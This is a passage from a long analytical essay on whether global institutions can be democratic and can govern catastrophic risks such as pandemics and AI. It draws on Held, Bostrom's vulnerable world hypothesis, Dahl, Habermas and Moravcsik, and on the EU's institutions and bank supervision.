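Schulz-Forberg also cites Immanuel Kant's idea that people should have had a part in writing any law that applies to them. The British political theorist David Held argued for global institutions from a broader principle, that everyone affected by a decision should share in making it. In *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), Held observed that elections make a government answer to its own voters, but its decisions about trade, pollution or interest rates also affect people abroad who have no vote.

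Held called his solution cosmopolitan democracy. States would survive, but under a common democratic law that protected individuals as well as governments. He wanted stronger regional parliaments, cross-border referendums, and a directly elected assembly at the UN. In the longer run, a growing share of the world's military force would pass to regional and global institutions. To decide which level should handle a problem, Held asked how many people it affects, how seriously it affects them, and whether a lower level could deal with it just as well.

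It is hard to say who is affected. A German decision to close nuclear power stations changes electricity prices in Austria, demand for uranium in Namibia and, very slightly, the climate in Bangladesh. Nobody can list the people affected until they know which decision the voters will make, and that depends on who votes. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that the safest answer is to include everyone any possible decision might affect, but this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

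Counting only the people a decision seriously affects shortens the list, but it works badly for catastrophic risks. Suppose a laboratory proposes experiments with a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that kills 1% of the world's 8 billion people. Each person's chance of dying is one in 100 million, which hardly counts as a serious effect, yet the expected number of deaths is 80. Judging seriousness by each person's likely loss would leave the decision to the laboratory's staff and neighbours. The whole world would be included if the rule considered the worst outcome instead.

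A narrower principle gives a say only to people who must obey the rules. A Malaysian company that has to follow American export rules for chips would get a say, but a Kenyan who might catch a disease from an American laboratory would not. This principle identifies the voters more clearly than Held's, but it leaves out most of the potential victims of a catastrophe.

Defenders of Held's principle can answer that people can have a say in a decision without voting on it. The Espoo Convention of 1991, a treaty that mainly covers Europe, requires a country planning a project such as a large dam or nuclear power station to notify any neighbour the project could seriously harm. People in the affected areas can comment on the environmental assessment, but the country that wants to build makes the final decision. A similar duty for dangerous biological research or AI training would be much easier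 to introduce than a world parliament, though it would let foreigners object to a project without giving them the power to stop it.

An elected assembly would also have trouble including China, which does not hold free national elections. Held wanted to begin with democratic peoples, but an assembly without China could not credibly govern emissions or AI. People would also have to accept being outvoted by foreigners, and Dahl and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas disagreed about whether they would. A world parliament might not choose safety either, because its voters might want cheap energy or faster progress in AI, as national voters often do. Held gives a strong reason to think the present system is unfair to people abroad, but a much weaker reason to think his alternative would prevent a catastrophe.

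### A black ball in the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what it would take to prevent a technological catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black ball yet because of luck rather than care.

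Nick Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his example, anyone could make one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not remove these materials from every home, and scientists would keep rediscovering the method, so people would eventually start destroying cities.

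The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The condition has three features:

- States can't watch and police their territory well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
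- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He describes four ways a technology could cause such devastation. The last column of the table summarises the remedies his argument suggests.

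| Type | Imagined example | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A physics experiment with a hidden flaw destroys the planet | Careful people who misjudge the risk | More caution by everyone able to run the experiment |
| 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear weapon | A few people who want mass destruction | Extremely reliable policing in every country |
| 2a | Whichever nuclear power strikes first escapes retaliation | Powerful states that fear waiting | Global governance |
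| 2b | Emissions warm the planet by 15–20°C | Very many people, each doing slight harm | Global governance and ordinary regulation |

A cheap method for making a pandemic virus would be a type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom places a race to build superintelligent AI under type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between releasing an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. Actual climate change is a milder version of type 2b.

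### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers two other options. The world could stop developing technology, but this would be almost impossible and a catastrophe in itself. It makes more sense to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. That delays the danger, but it doesn't help in the long run if no protection exists.

The other way is to reduce the number of people who want mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut the type 1 risk by only 5–10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to bring down civilisation with a future technology. It might be anywhere from one to 100,000. If each power of ten in that range is about equally likely, halving the number of dangerous people makes a difference in only about 6% of cases.

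Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is both willing to cause mass destruction and impossible to deter, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide whose attacks would have to be prevented. If each of 8,000 people tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would still be lost. If one success were enough to start a civilisation-ending pandemic, stopping all but one attempt in a million would still leave a nearly 1% chance of that pandemic.

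To show what such policing could involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software analyzes the recordings, and officers intervene when the software detects something suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

Global governance matters because a single country could undermine the surveillance carried out by all the others. If one state refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, a terrorist could work there. Domestic surveillance also does nothing about dangerous governments, as in type 2a. Bostrom therefore thinks that a general ability to survive black balls would require both extremely effective policing and a way to make every state cooperate.

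Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says it gives a considerable reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but that other considerations might outweigh it. He stops well short of calling for a world police state, deliberately says little about the drawbacks, and offers no overall verdict.

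His argument requires only the power to prevent a few extreme harms, not a world government or the power to make states cooperate on everything else. Under the hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could supply that power by imposing its will in an emergency. Most of the world would then have no say, which makes the argument very different from Held's.

### The danger of a permanent tyranny

The obvious objection is that a system able to stop anyone from destroying the world could also stop anyone from removing its rulers. Lerner's warning about a global sovereign applies here. Bostrom concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that a bad regime might never allow experiments that could reveal a better one. Heavy surveillance might also create some of the enemies it was meant to detect.

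Waiting for a clear danger before moving authority above the state would avoid much of this risk. Bostrom doubts that waiting would work, because a blogger could publish a method for mass destruction and leave governments only hours or days to respond. States also have a poor record of acting even on dangers everyone can see. They knew for decades that nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people but achieved only limited disarmament.

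Bostrom suggests building the surveillance system early and leaving most of it unused, while admitting that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". The system might still lower the overall risk of tyranny if frightened governments would otherwise build something worse during a crisis. This is possible, but a government could make the same argument for almost any dangerous power, and Bostrom has no evidence about how often the argument would be right.

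His main safeguard is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Suppose five parties hold keys, and each has a 10% chance of approving an abuse. If they decide independently, the chance that all five approve it is one in 100,000. But if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency, the chance that all five approve a necessary action is just 59%. Requiring fewer approvals would make the system faster but easier to abuse. The keyholders would also no longer be independent if one government or movement came to control them all.

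How much of this risk is worth taking depends on what the system would prevent. Humanity could probably recover from losing 15% of its people, but it might never recover from a global tyranny with total surveillance. Bostrom's argument is therefore much stronger for preventing extinction than for preventing disasters near his 15% threshold. Such a system is also hard to justify while nobody knows whether a technology that dangerous is possible.

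Bostrom says it may be prudent to start with limited measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology, he suggests background checks for some laboratory staff, better tracking of key equipment, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that people do not need their own machines. These measures would not protect against every black ball, but they could make a biological catastrophe less likely without requiring everyone to wear a surveillance device. A state that refused to supervise its DNA suppliers would still be a problem, but giving an international agency authority over that one industry would be a far smaller step than creating a world government.

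## Whether democracy depends on the nation-state

An international agency that supervised only DNA suppliers could still overrule an elected government. Lerner and Rabkin object that voting means little unless the voters already agree on who belongs to the group. If they are right, people lose some control over their lives when authority moves above the state, even when the move makes them safer.

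### From city-states to countries

For about two thousand years, most people who wrote about democracy thought it could work only in a city-state. Dahl (1984), in *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, gives two reasons. Citizens had to be able to meet and vote on laws themselves, and they had to be similar enough in religion, language and wealth to agree on what was good for the city. As late as 1762, the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau rejected electing representatives to make laws.

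Even in the ancient world, a city could have far too many citizens for its assembly. Athens had about 60,000 adult male citizens at its height, while Greek city-states typically had between 2,000 and 10,000. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, calculates that if each of 10,000 citizens spoke for ten minutes, the meeting would last 208 eight-hour days. Most people at a meeting only listen, even in small towns. At 1,129 town meetings in Vermont between 1970 and 1994, average attendance peaked at 139, and 45 people spoke.

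Electing representatives removed the limit on a democracy's size. According to *The Past and Future of Democracy* (Dahl, 1999), many of the men who wrote the American constitution in 1787 knew that a republic of thirteen states contradicted the accepted wisdom that republics had to be small. James Madison, one of the constitution's main designers, argued that size was an advantage because no single faction could easily dominate a large and varied country. By the 1830s, when the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville described the United States, the republic plainly worked, at least for white men.

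Citizens lost most of their direct part in government when democracy moved from the city-state to the nation-state. When Dahl wrote, a member of the US House of Representatives had more than 400,000 adult constituents, and giving each ten minutes would have taken over twenty years. In return, citizens got a government that could do more. Larger states could defend themselves better than city-states such as Athens, which fell to Macedon, and Venice, the last great city republic, which surrendered to Napoleon without a fight. Later, larger states could also run railways, pension schemes and public health services.

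Dahl calls the system that developed in these countries "polyarchy". It consists of near-universal voting rights, an equally wide right to run for office, fair elections, free expression, independent sources of information, freedom to form parties and other organisations, and a government that responds to election results. By his count, about 40 of the world's 160 or so countries had all seven in 1984.

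The limited time representatives have for each constituent does not explain why democracy should stop at the nation-state. In a world parliament of 1,000 members, each would represent nearly six million adults and would need more than three centuries to spend ten minutes with each of them. But an American representative would need twenty years, which is already impossible. Almost all the loss of direct participation came with the move from towns to countries.

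### Language, membership and losing a vote

The nation is the usual candidate for the community that democracy needs. In 1861 the British philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that free institutions are "next to impossible" in a country made up of different nationalities, especially if they speak different languages. Each group would read its own newspapers and hear its own leaders, so the country would have no common public opinion to hold the government to account. Cheap machine translation has weakened this argument a little, but people still need a reason to care about foreigners' debates.

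The political scientist Dankwart Rustow thought a shared language mattered less than agreement on who the people are. He argued in 1970 that a country can become democratic only if nearly all its citizens have no doubt about which political community they belong to. A vote cannot settle this, because somebody must first decide who gets to vote. In the British general election of 1918, a party that wanted Irish independence won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats. Those were a small minority of the seats in the United Kingdom as a whole, and the party's opponents won most of the seats in what became Northern Ireland, so which side had a majority depended on where the border was drawn.

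Democracy also depends on people accepting the result when they lose. A voter with an even chance of losing each vote has about a one in a thousand chance of losing ten in a row. If people vote by nationality, members of a minority lose all ten, so they have little reason to keep accepting the results.

Taxes are a harder test of solidarity than votes. In the early 1990s, West Germans sent roughly 4–5% of their yearly output to the former East Germany, with some complaints. In 2010, emergency loans to Greece, repayable with interest, caused a much angrier argument in Germany. The comparison is imperfect because many Germans thought the Greek government had caused its own problems, but fellow feeling toward East Germans probably explains a good part of the difference.

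### India and Switzerland

India is the strongest evidence against Mill. Its constitution lists 22 languages, and the largest, Hindi, is the first language of fewer than half its people. When India became a republic in 1950, fewer than one in five Indians could read. About 640 million people voted in its 2024 general election, a turnout of 66%. India redrew many of its state borders along linguistic lines and kept English for official business alongside Hindi. Its democracy has had one clear break, from 1975 to 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi jailed opponents and censored the press before calling an election, which she lost.

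Rustow's condition fits India better. The partition of 1947 settled who would belong to India and who to Pakistan, but hundreds of thousands of people died, possibly more than a million. In Kashmir, where many people never accepted the result, the Indian government has relied heavily on soldiers. Even elsewhere, Indians worry about being outvoted. In the 1970s parliament froze each state's share of seats for decades, partly so that states whose populations grew more slowly, many in the south, would not lose influence to the north.

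Switzerland has four national languages, and its German and French speakers follow different newspapers and television channels. In 1992, 50.3% of Swiss voters rejected membership of the European Economic Area, which would have tied their economy more closely to the EU's. Every French-speaking canton (roughly a small state) voted in favour, but all of them accepted the result. Swiss rules make losing a vote easier to accept, because the cantons keep wide powers and a constitutional change needs a majority of cantons as well as of voters.

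Swiss national unity developed partly after the country's federal institutions were in place. Switzerland fought a short civil war in 1847 and adopted its federal constitution a year later, when many Catholics on the losing side felt little loyalty to it. Decades of shared government, schools and military service helped them come to see themselves as Swiss.

India and Switzerland may give too optimistic a picture, because they are among the states that held together. Czechoslovakia split peacefully in 1993, Yugoslavia broke up in a series of wars, and Belgium, whose main parties are divided by language, took 541 days to form a government after its 2010 election. These cases suggest that democracy doesn't need a common language, but that it is in serious trouble when large groups reject the political community. India and Switzerland are also states, with taxes, courts and police, so they cannot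 show that democracy would work without a state.

### Dahl's case against democratic international bodies

Dahl thought that democracy was unlikely to make a second jump, from countries to international organisations. Dahl gives the argument in several steps:

1. Even in old and stable democracies, citizens have great difficulty controlling foreign policy. They would find it harder still to control an international body.
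2. To match national democracies, the body would need equally effective ways for citizens to take part. Citizens would have to know and care about its decisions roughly as much as they do about national ones.
3. That would require public debate across borders, something like competing parties, and elected representatives able to control the body's officials.
4. Countries differ enormously in population. If every person's vote counted equally, large countries would keep outvoting small ones. If small countries got extra weight, citizens would no longer be equal.
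5. Some decisions would hurt particular countries. To accept them, the losers would probably need a common identity and political culture, which could take generations to develop.

He thought it highly unlikely that all these conditions would be met. He therefore expected diplomats, ministers, officials and business leaders to make most decisions by bargaining with one another, and wrote that to call this democratic "would be to rob the term of all meaning".

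The fourth step is weaker than the rest, because national democracies have the same problem. California has about 67 times as many people as Wyoming, but each elects two US senators. The fifth step has more support. In 2015 EU ministers voted to share out 120,000 asylum seekers who had arrived in Italy and Greece. Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Romania voted against. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in the EU's top court and lost in 2017. Hungary still took nobody, whereas the French-speaking Swiss had accepted defeat on a question at least as important. The court found only in 2020, after the scheme had ended, that Hungary had broken its obligations.

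Dahl describes a dilemma in which citizens have more influence in a small political unit, but a large one can deal with more of the problems they care about. He doesn't conclude from this that countries should avoid international bodies. Suppose each of the fifty states in the earlier climate example has 10 million people. Each citizen has one ten-millionth of the say in a national vote, but one five-hundred-millionth, or fifty times less, in a joint vote of all fifty states.

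But in a national vote, citizens have only poor options, because a state that cuts its emissions alone ends up worse off. In a joint vote, they can also choose an option that leaves every state better off. A citizen might reasonably prefer a tiny say in a choice that includes a good option to a larger say in one that doesn't. On a problem that a country can solve alone, such as the quality of its schools, citizens would lose influence in a joint vote and gain nothing in return. A treaty could provide the good option without a joint vote, but only if states joined and kept to it.

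### Rabkin on accountability

Rabkin objects less to the size of international bodies than to how they get their power. *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik, 2007) summarises his view that such bodies lack legitimacy because elites set their agendas, voters never clearly gave them authority, and nobody can hold them directly to account. Critics like him also worry that court rulings and official practice can expand a treaty's meaning over the years without another vote at home. *Defending Democracy from the DoDOs* (2026) takes a similar view of power escaping democratic control. Much like Lerner, it calls for international cooperation to rely on local experiments and competition between jurisdictions.

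Keohane and colleagues describe the usual defenses of international bodies. Member governments control most appointments and decisions, which gives voters some control. National parliaments approve treaties, and countries can generally withdraw. Finally, these bodies achieve things no country could achieve alone. Britain used its right to withdraw when it left the EU in 2020, after 52% of voters chose to leave in a referendum.

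A country's ability to withdraw from an international agreement helps protect its democracy, but it makes the agreement less reliable against catastrophic risk. A country that leaves a trade agreement mostly harms itself and its trading partners, whereas one that leaves an agreement on laboratory safety could endanger everyone. The designers of a safety body would therefore want to make leaving difficult, but the harder they made it, the weaker their answer to Rabkin would be.

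### Whether a people can come later

The Swiss experience raises the possibility that common institutions could create the loyalty Dahl thought they would need. Hwang's *Konstitutionalisierung jenseits der Demokratie?* describes a 1995 debate over this between Dieter Grimm and Jürgen Habermas. Grimm, then a judge on Germany's Constitutional Court, denied that a European people existed, and so questioned the idea of a European constitution. Weiler's *The State "über alles"* (1995) calls this kind of argument the "No Demos Thesis". A demos is a people who regard themselves as one political community and accept being outvoted within it.

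Grimm's concern was communication among Europeans; he did not say they needed a common ancestry. Europe had no common newspapers, few real cross-border parties and no language in which most of its people could argue. In his view, if the European Parliament gained the full powers of a national one, national parliaments would lose control, and nothing equally democratic would replace it.

Habermas replied that nations did not exist before politics. Schools, newspapers, conscription and elections had turned the inhabitants of nineteenth-century states into Germans or Italians, and a shared constitution could help unite Europeans in a similar way. They would need only to accept common laws and argue about them in public, even if they did not feel like one nation. By 2001, when he wrote *Why Europe Needs a Constitution*, he thought Europe had more to conserve than to invent. He wanted to preserve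 the nation-state's achievements, including social welfare as well as civil rights, beyond its borders.

Events in the following years gave each of them some support. In 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution, though governments later put much of its content into an ordinary treaty. Yet about three-quarters of people in EU surveys now say they feel like EU citizens, although saying so demands much less of them than paying for Greek pensions or accepting asylum seekers. Habermas was probably right that institutions can help to form a people, but this may take much longer than the time available to govern a dangerous technology.

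### Judging international bodies by real democracies

Moravcsik (2004) argues in *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?* that critics compare international bodies with an ideal that no country meets. In real democracies most people ignore most issues most of the time. Politicians also hand many decisions to central bankers, judges and regulators whom voters can't remove. If an international body performs about as well as the national systems it partly replaces, he would give it the benefit of the doubt.

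His main example is the EU, which he says, to a first approximation, "does not tax, spend, implement, or coerce". When he wrote, its budget was limited to about 1.3% of its members' output, and its staff was about one-fortieth the size of the American federal government's civilian workforce. Its officials had the most freedom in areas such as central banking and competition policy, where national governments also tend to keep politicians at a distance. The EU was not mainly responsible for any of the five issues that mattered most to West European voters, which were health care, education, crime, pensions and taxes.

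Some of this is out of date. The EU has since borrowed hundreds of billions of euros for pandemic recovery, set up its own corps of border guards and supervised national budgets more closely. Moravcsik also admitted that the European Central Bank was more independent of politicians than any national central bank he knew of. He doubted that his favourable verdict would apply to international bodies in general, because it depended on member states that were influential, democratic and competent.

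His argument works well for an agency that checks whether companies screen DNA orders. That job is rather like licensing medicines, which few people want to decide by popular vote. The argument works much less well for the planetary agencies that Blake and Gilman propose. If an agency ordered a government to activate its emergency plans and close the schools, everyone would notice, and many would want to vote out whoever was responsible. Health and education are two of the five subjects that the EU mostly left alone.

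*Can International Organisations Be Democratic?* goes further than Moravcsik and tries to use Dahl's own concept of polyarchy to refute his conclusion. It argues that the UN General Assembly is a kind of global polyarchy because so many countries have an equal say there. But equality between countries is very different from equality between people. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has one vote, as does India, with more than 1.4 billion. Many of the governments casting those votes do not hold free elections. Dahl's definition of polyarchy includes fair elections and near-universal voting rights, and the General Assembly has neither.

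### Whether outside rules can improve democracy at home

Some defenders of international bodies think these bodies can make national democracy work better. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik's *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, the published version of the 2007 paper, treats popular participation as only one part of democracy, along with restraining special interests, protecting minorities and keeping policy debate well informed. International rules may strengthen these other parts enough to justify some loss of participation.

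Trade is their main example. Suppose a tariff costs each of 100 million households $5 a year and earns ten companies $30 million each. The country loses $200 million overall. But the companies will lobby hard to keep the tariff, and no household will campaign against it over $5. If a trade agreement lowers foreign tariffs in return for lower tariffs at home, exporters have a reason to lobby against the tariff. The agreement may then bring policy closer to what most people would want if they paid attention.

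A similar argument applies to dangerous technologies. An AI company might persuade its own government to weaken a safety rule, but it would have more trouble if the rule were part of an agreement with twenty other countries.

Keohane and colleagues concede that international rules can also conflict with what the public wants. In 1991 a trade panel ruled against an American law that protected dolphins from tuna fishing. After protests, the ruling never took effect, and a 1998 decision about sea turtles was much friendlier to environmental rules. They also accept that if an international body kept overriding the informed and fairly represented will of the people, the result would be "benign technocracy, perhaps, but not democracy".

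*Multilateralism and Democracy* (Gartzke and Naoi, 2011) argues against trading representation for other values, because representation is the defining feature of democracy. International bodies and democracy can both make society better without the bodies making it more democratic. National governments can also restrain lobbyists through their own reforms, without giving up any control.

They also doubt that special interests have less influence over international bodies. Special interests lobby whoever holds power, so a body that can override national lobbyists will soon attract its own. They cite research showing that donations from banks influenced how members of Congress voted on funding for the International Monetary Fund, and other studies of governments using foreign aid to buy votes at the UN and the International Whaling Commission. Voters can remove a corrupt politician, but most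 international bodies have no elections, and the governments that are supposed to discipline these bodies are often the same ones the bodies are meant to correct.

Even the trade example is disputed. The 1934 American law that began the move towards lower tariffs was a national one. It allowed the president to make deals with one country at a time, and according to Gartzke and Naoi, its purpose was to help exporters. Consumers benefited mainly as a side effect.

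Gartzke and Naoi have the stronger argument about terminology. If voters have less say and policy improves, it is clearer to call the result good government than more democracy. The exchange may still be worthwhile, and people may sensibly choose to limit their own governments. Capture is a more serious danger for AI than for trade, because a few companies employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models. An international agency would probably have to hire from those companies or take their advice. Requiring national parliaments to renew the agency's powers every few years would give voters some protection, but it would also give lobbyists regular opportunities to weaken the agency.

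### Who can remove whom in the EU

The democratic deficit is the charge that a body holds power without adequate control by the people it governs. The EU is the best case for testing this charge, because no other international body has a directly elected parliament with comparable powers. Turnout in European elections fell from 62% in 1979 to 43% in 2014, then recovered to 51% in both 2019 and 2024. In 2024 it ranged from about 21% in Croatia to 89% in Belgium, where voting is compulsory.

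These figures are low compared with Germany's 2025 national election, in which about 83% voted, but they are not unusual among democracies. In Switzerland's 2023 federal election, 47% of voters took part, and about 46% of eligible Americans voted in the 2022 midterms. But the Swiss and the Americans usually know what their parliaments do, whereas many Europeans use European elections mainly to punish or reward their national government.

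In EU surveys in 2024, however, about half of respondents said they tended to trust the EU, compared with about a third for their national government. Trust in the EU had fallen to roughly 31% during the euro crisis, so it depends a good deal on how things are going. Trusting an institution also doesn't mean having control over it. People often trust judges and soldiers more than politicians, perhaps partly because they don't see judges and soldiers arguing.

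The power to remove officials is a better measure of control:

| Who holds power | Who can remove them | How |
|---|---|---|
| A government minister voting on EU laws | That minister's own government, parliament and voters | As in any national matter |
| A member of the European Parliament | Voters in that member's country | An election every five years |
| The European Commission | The European Parliament | Two-thirds of the votes cast, which must include a majority of all members |
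| The president of the European Central Bank | The EU's top court | Only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job |
| A judge on the EU's top court | The court's other judges and senior legal advisers | Only by unanimous agreement that the judge is no longer fit to serve |

The Parliament has never used its power to dismiss the Commission, but the whole Commission resigned once, in 1999, over mismanagement and favouritism, when it seemed likely to lose a vote. In July 2025 a motion to dismiss Ursula von der Leyen's Commission failed by 360 votes to 175.

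Voters can therefore remove almost everyone who makes EU laws, but not in a single election. A Dutch voter who dislikes an EU law can vote against the Dutch government and some Dutch members of the European Parliament. But the Dutch minister may have opposed the law and been outvoted by ministers who answer to voters in other countries. In July 2024, by contrast, British voters replaced their whole government in one election. The political scientist Peter Mair argued that people who cannot vote for an opposition within the EU end up opposing the EU itself.

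The table supports Moravcsik on judges and central bankers, whom national voters usually can't remove either, and Dahl on the lack of a contest between a government and an opposition. The deficit is real, but smaller than in almost any other international body, and far smaller than in the G20 or the UN Security Council, where citizens elect no members.

### Whether scale is the obstacle

A large population alone does not make democracy impossible. India is a democracy with about three times as many people as the EU, and its voter turnout is higher. Democracy monitors have lowered its ratings in recent years because of pressure on journalists and the opposition. But they made similar complaints about Hungary, a country of fewer than 10 million people, when Viktor Orbán was in power.

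Small international bodies can also lack popular control, which suggests that population is not the main problem. The Benelux Union of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg covers about 30 million people, fewer than Poland. Its ministers make decisions by agreement, and its assembly of national members of parliament can only advise them. The union lacks popular control because its members are governments. Hardly anyone seems to mind, probably because it decides little that people care about.

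More comparisons of this kind would help. *Polyarchies, Competitive Oligarchies, or Inclusive Hegemonies?* (Lopes 2015) adapts Dahl's concept of polyarchy to compare 23 intergovernmental organisations, but all of them are global. A study that included small regional bodies could show whether popular control declines as population grows or is weak wherever governments vote instead of citizens. Gartzke and Naoi also want researchers to examine how international bodies change decision-making inside countries, not only whether people end up better off. Researchers could, for example, compare how often companies get their way before and after a government hands a decision to an international body.

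The EU could provide a more direct test by letting voters choose the head of the Commission. It has tried this only half-heartedly. In 2014 the main party groups named their candidates before the election, and turnout did not rise. In 2019 national leaders passed over all the named candidates and chose von der Leyen. If the winner of a Europe-wide vote got the job several times in a row, Habermas's view would look much stronger if turnout rose and parties began to campaign across borders, and Grimm's would look much stronger if people kept voting about national politics.

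Even high turnout would not show that people were willing to lose a vote. The best evidence would come from decisions that impose a visible burden on a country against its will, as the asylum vote did, because a government can easily accept losing on something its voters haven't noticed. Researchers could check whether outvoted countries comply more readily after decades of shared institutions, and whether they comply when nobody can force them. A body that tried to stop a profitable but dangerous AI project would need that voluntary compliance starting with its first serious decision.

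## Whether states will hand over regulatory power: the European Union

Governments have seldom let an international body make such decisions against their will. The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks have measured how often they do, distinguishing two ways of giving up control. States can delegate authority to people who do not take their orders, such as an organisation's permanent staff or judges, or pool it by deciding together and letting a majority outvote the rest.

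*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) scored 72 organisations on delegation and pooling and found almost no correlation between the two. In 2010 the EU had the most delegation, while the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank had the most pooling. But a country's votes at the IMF depend largely on the size of its economy. The United States, the strongest member, has about 16.5% of the votes, and the biggest decisions need 85%, so it can veto them despite the pooling.

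The scores run from 0, where states keep all control, to 1. In *From Scoring to Aggregation*, Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017) lower the score for non-binding decisions. A body that sets policy by simple majority starts at 1, but they multiply this by 0.25 if its decisions are only recommendations. A body that needs unanimity starts at 0.33 and keeps that score if its decisions are binding. A binding unanimous decision therefore scores slightly higher than a majority vote on a recommendation.

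Among 51 organisations that existed from 1975 to 2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35. States let officials draft budgets and proposals but almost never let them make the final decision. Across a larger set of 76 organisations, delegation of final decisions averaged 0.05, and at least three-quarters of the yearly scores were zero.

Organisations with a wide range of tasks tend to have more delegation but less pooling. Hooghe and Marks think this is because governments want help with complex work but fear being outvoted on issues their own voters will notice. The organisations that pool the most tend to be worldwide ones with a specific task, such as the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization. This mildly supports Blake and Gilman's proposal to give each planetary agency one subject. But a climate agency's subject would be broad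 in practice, since limits on emissions affect power stations, farms and cars.

The scores describe an organisation's formal rules, which can be stronger than the organisation itself. Hooghe and colleagues rank the court of ECOWAS, a West African bloc, as the third most authoritative in their data, but Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all under military rule, left the bloc in January 2025.

### How EU law binds the members

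The EU may act only where its members have given it power by treaty, a rule known as conferral. Changing the treaties requires every member's agreement. The EU's top court, the Court of Justice, enforced conferral in 2000 when it struck down an EU ban on tobacco advertising, because the members had given the EU power to remove obstacles to trade but no general power to make health policy.

Within those limits, ministers and the European Parliament pass most laws by majority vote, so no country can block a law alone. Decisions on taxes and foreign policy still mostly require unanimity.

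The Court of Justice gave EU law much of its strength in two cases about small sums of money. The Dutch company Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical from West Germany, and customs officers charged it a duty of 8% instead of 3%, although the member states had promised by treaty not to raise duties. Under an ordinary treaty, only another government could have complained. In 1963 the court held that the company could rely on the treaty in a Dutch court, a principle lawyers call direct effect.

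The other case began when Flaminio Costa, an Italian lawyer, refused to pay an electricity bill of less than 2,000 lire because he objected to Italy nationalising its power companies. Italy had passed its nationalisation law after joining the treaty, and Italian courts normally applied whichever law was newer. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the Court of Justice held that a member state cannot override EU law by passing a law of its own, a principle known as primacy.

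The two rulings turned national judges into enforcers of EU law. A government can often ignore an international tribunal with few consequences, but defying its own courts may cause a constitutional crisis. No global body for climate, disease or AI has a similar means of enforcement.

The Court of Justice has also had the power since 1993 to fine members that disregard its judgments. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for failing to carry out an earlier judgment on asylum. Hungary did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Hungary. A body that gives its members no money would have had to rely on Hungary to pay voluntarily.

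### From coal to banks

In 1951 six countries agreed to put coal and steel, the raw materials of war, under an independent High Authority. The Authority made final decisions on its budget and some policies until 1967. Hooghe and colleagues found only one other secretariat that made final decisions. When the six extended their cooperation to trade and farming, they left most final decisions with ministers.

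Governments also took decades to use some of the powers they had agreed to share. The 1957 treaty provided for more majority voting from 1966. President Charles de Gaulle objected and kept French ministers away from meetings for about seven months. The other governments then accepted that they would keep talking rather than outvote a country that had a very important interest at stake. Contested votes stayed rare until the Single European Act of 1987 extended majority voting to most rules of the single market. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher disliked European authority but accepted the change because other countries could have used a veto to keep British businesses out.

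Bank supervision shows which powers governments will give up under pressure. Before 2014 each country supervised its own banks, often leniently, although a bank failure could harm neighbouring countries. Ireland spent about €64 billion, roughly 40% of a year's output, rescuing its banks, and its government then needed emergency loans. In June 2012 Spain asked for up to €100 billion for its banks, and many investors doubted that the euro would survive.

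Spain wanted the euro countries' rescue fund to support troubled banks directly. Germany and other creditors did not want to pay for banks that somebody else supervised. On 29 June 2012 the euro countries' leaders agreed that the fund could support banks directly once a common supervisor existed. The European Central Bank (ECB) took on that role in November 2014, supervising about 120 banks that together held more than 80% of the euro area's banking assets. It can inspect a bank, make it raise more capital, fine it or withdraw its licence. It withdrew the licence of Malta's Pilatus Bank in 2018.

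Two years is fast for a transfer of this size. A 1992 treaty allowed governments to give the ECB supervisory tasks by unanimous vote, so they did not need a new treaty, which could have required referendums. The ECB also already existed, and investors trusted it.

Even then, governments gave up only what the crisis seemed to require. Germany kept its small savings banks mainly under national supervision. The Commission proposed common deposit insurance in 2015, but German savers might have ended up paying for Italian banks, and the members had still not agreed to it ten years later. Spain had accepted the bargain because it promised banks direct support from the rescue fund. The supervisor stayed in place although no bank ever received that support.

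### Powers over AI developers

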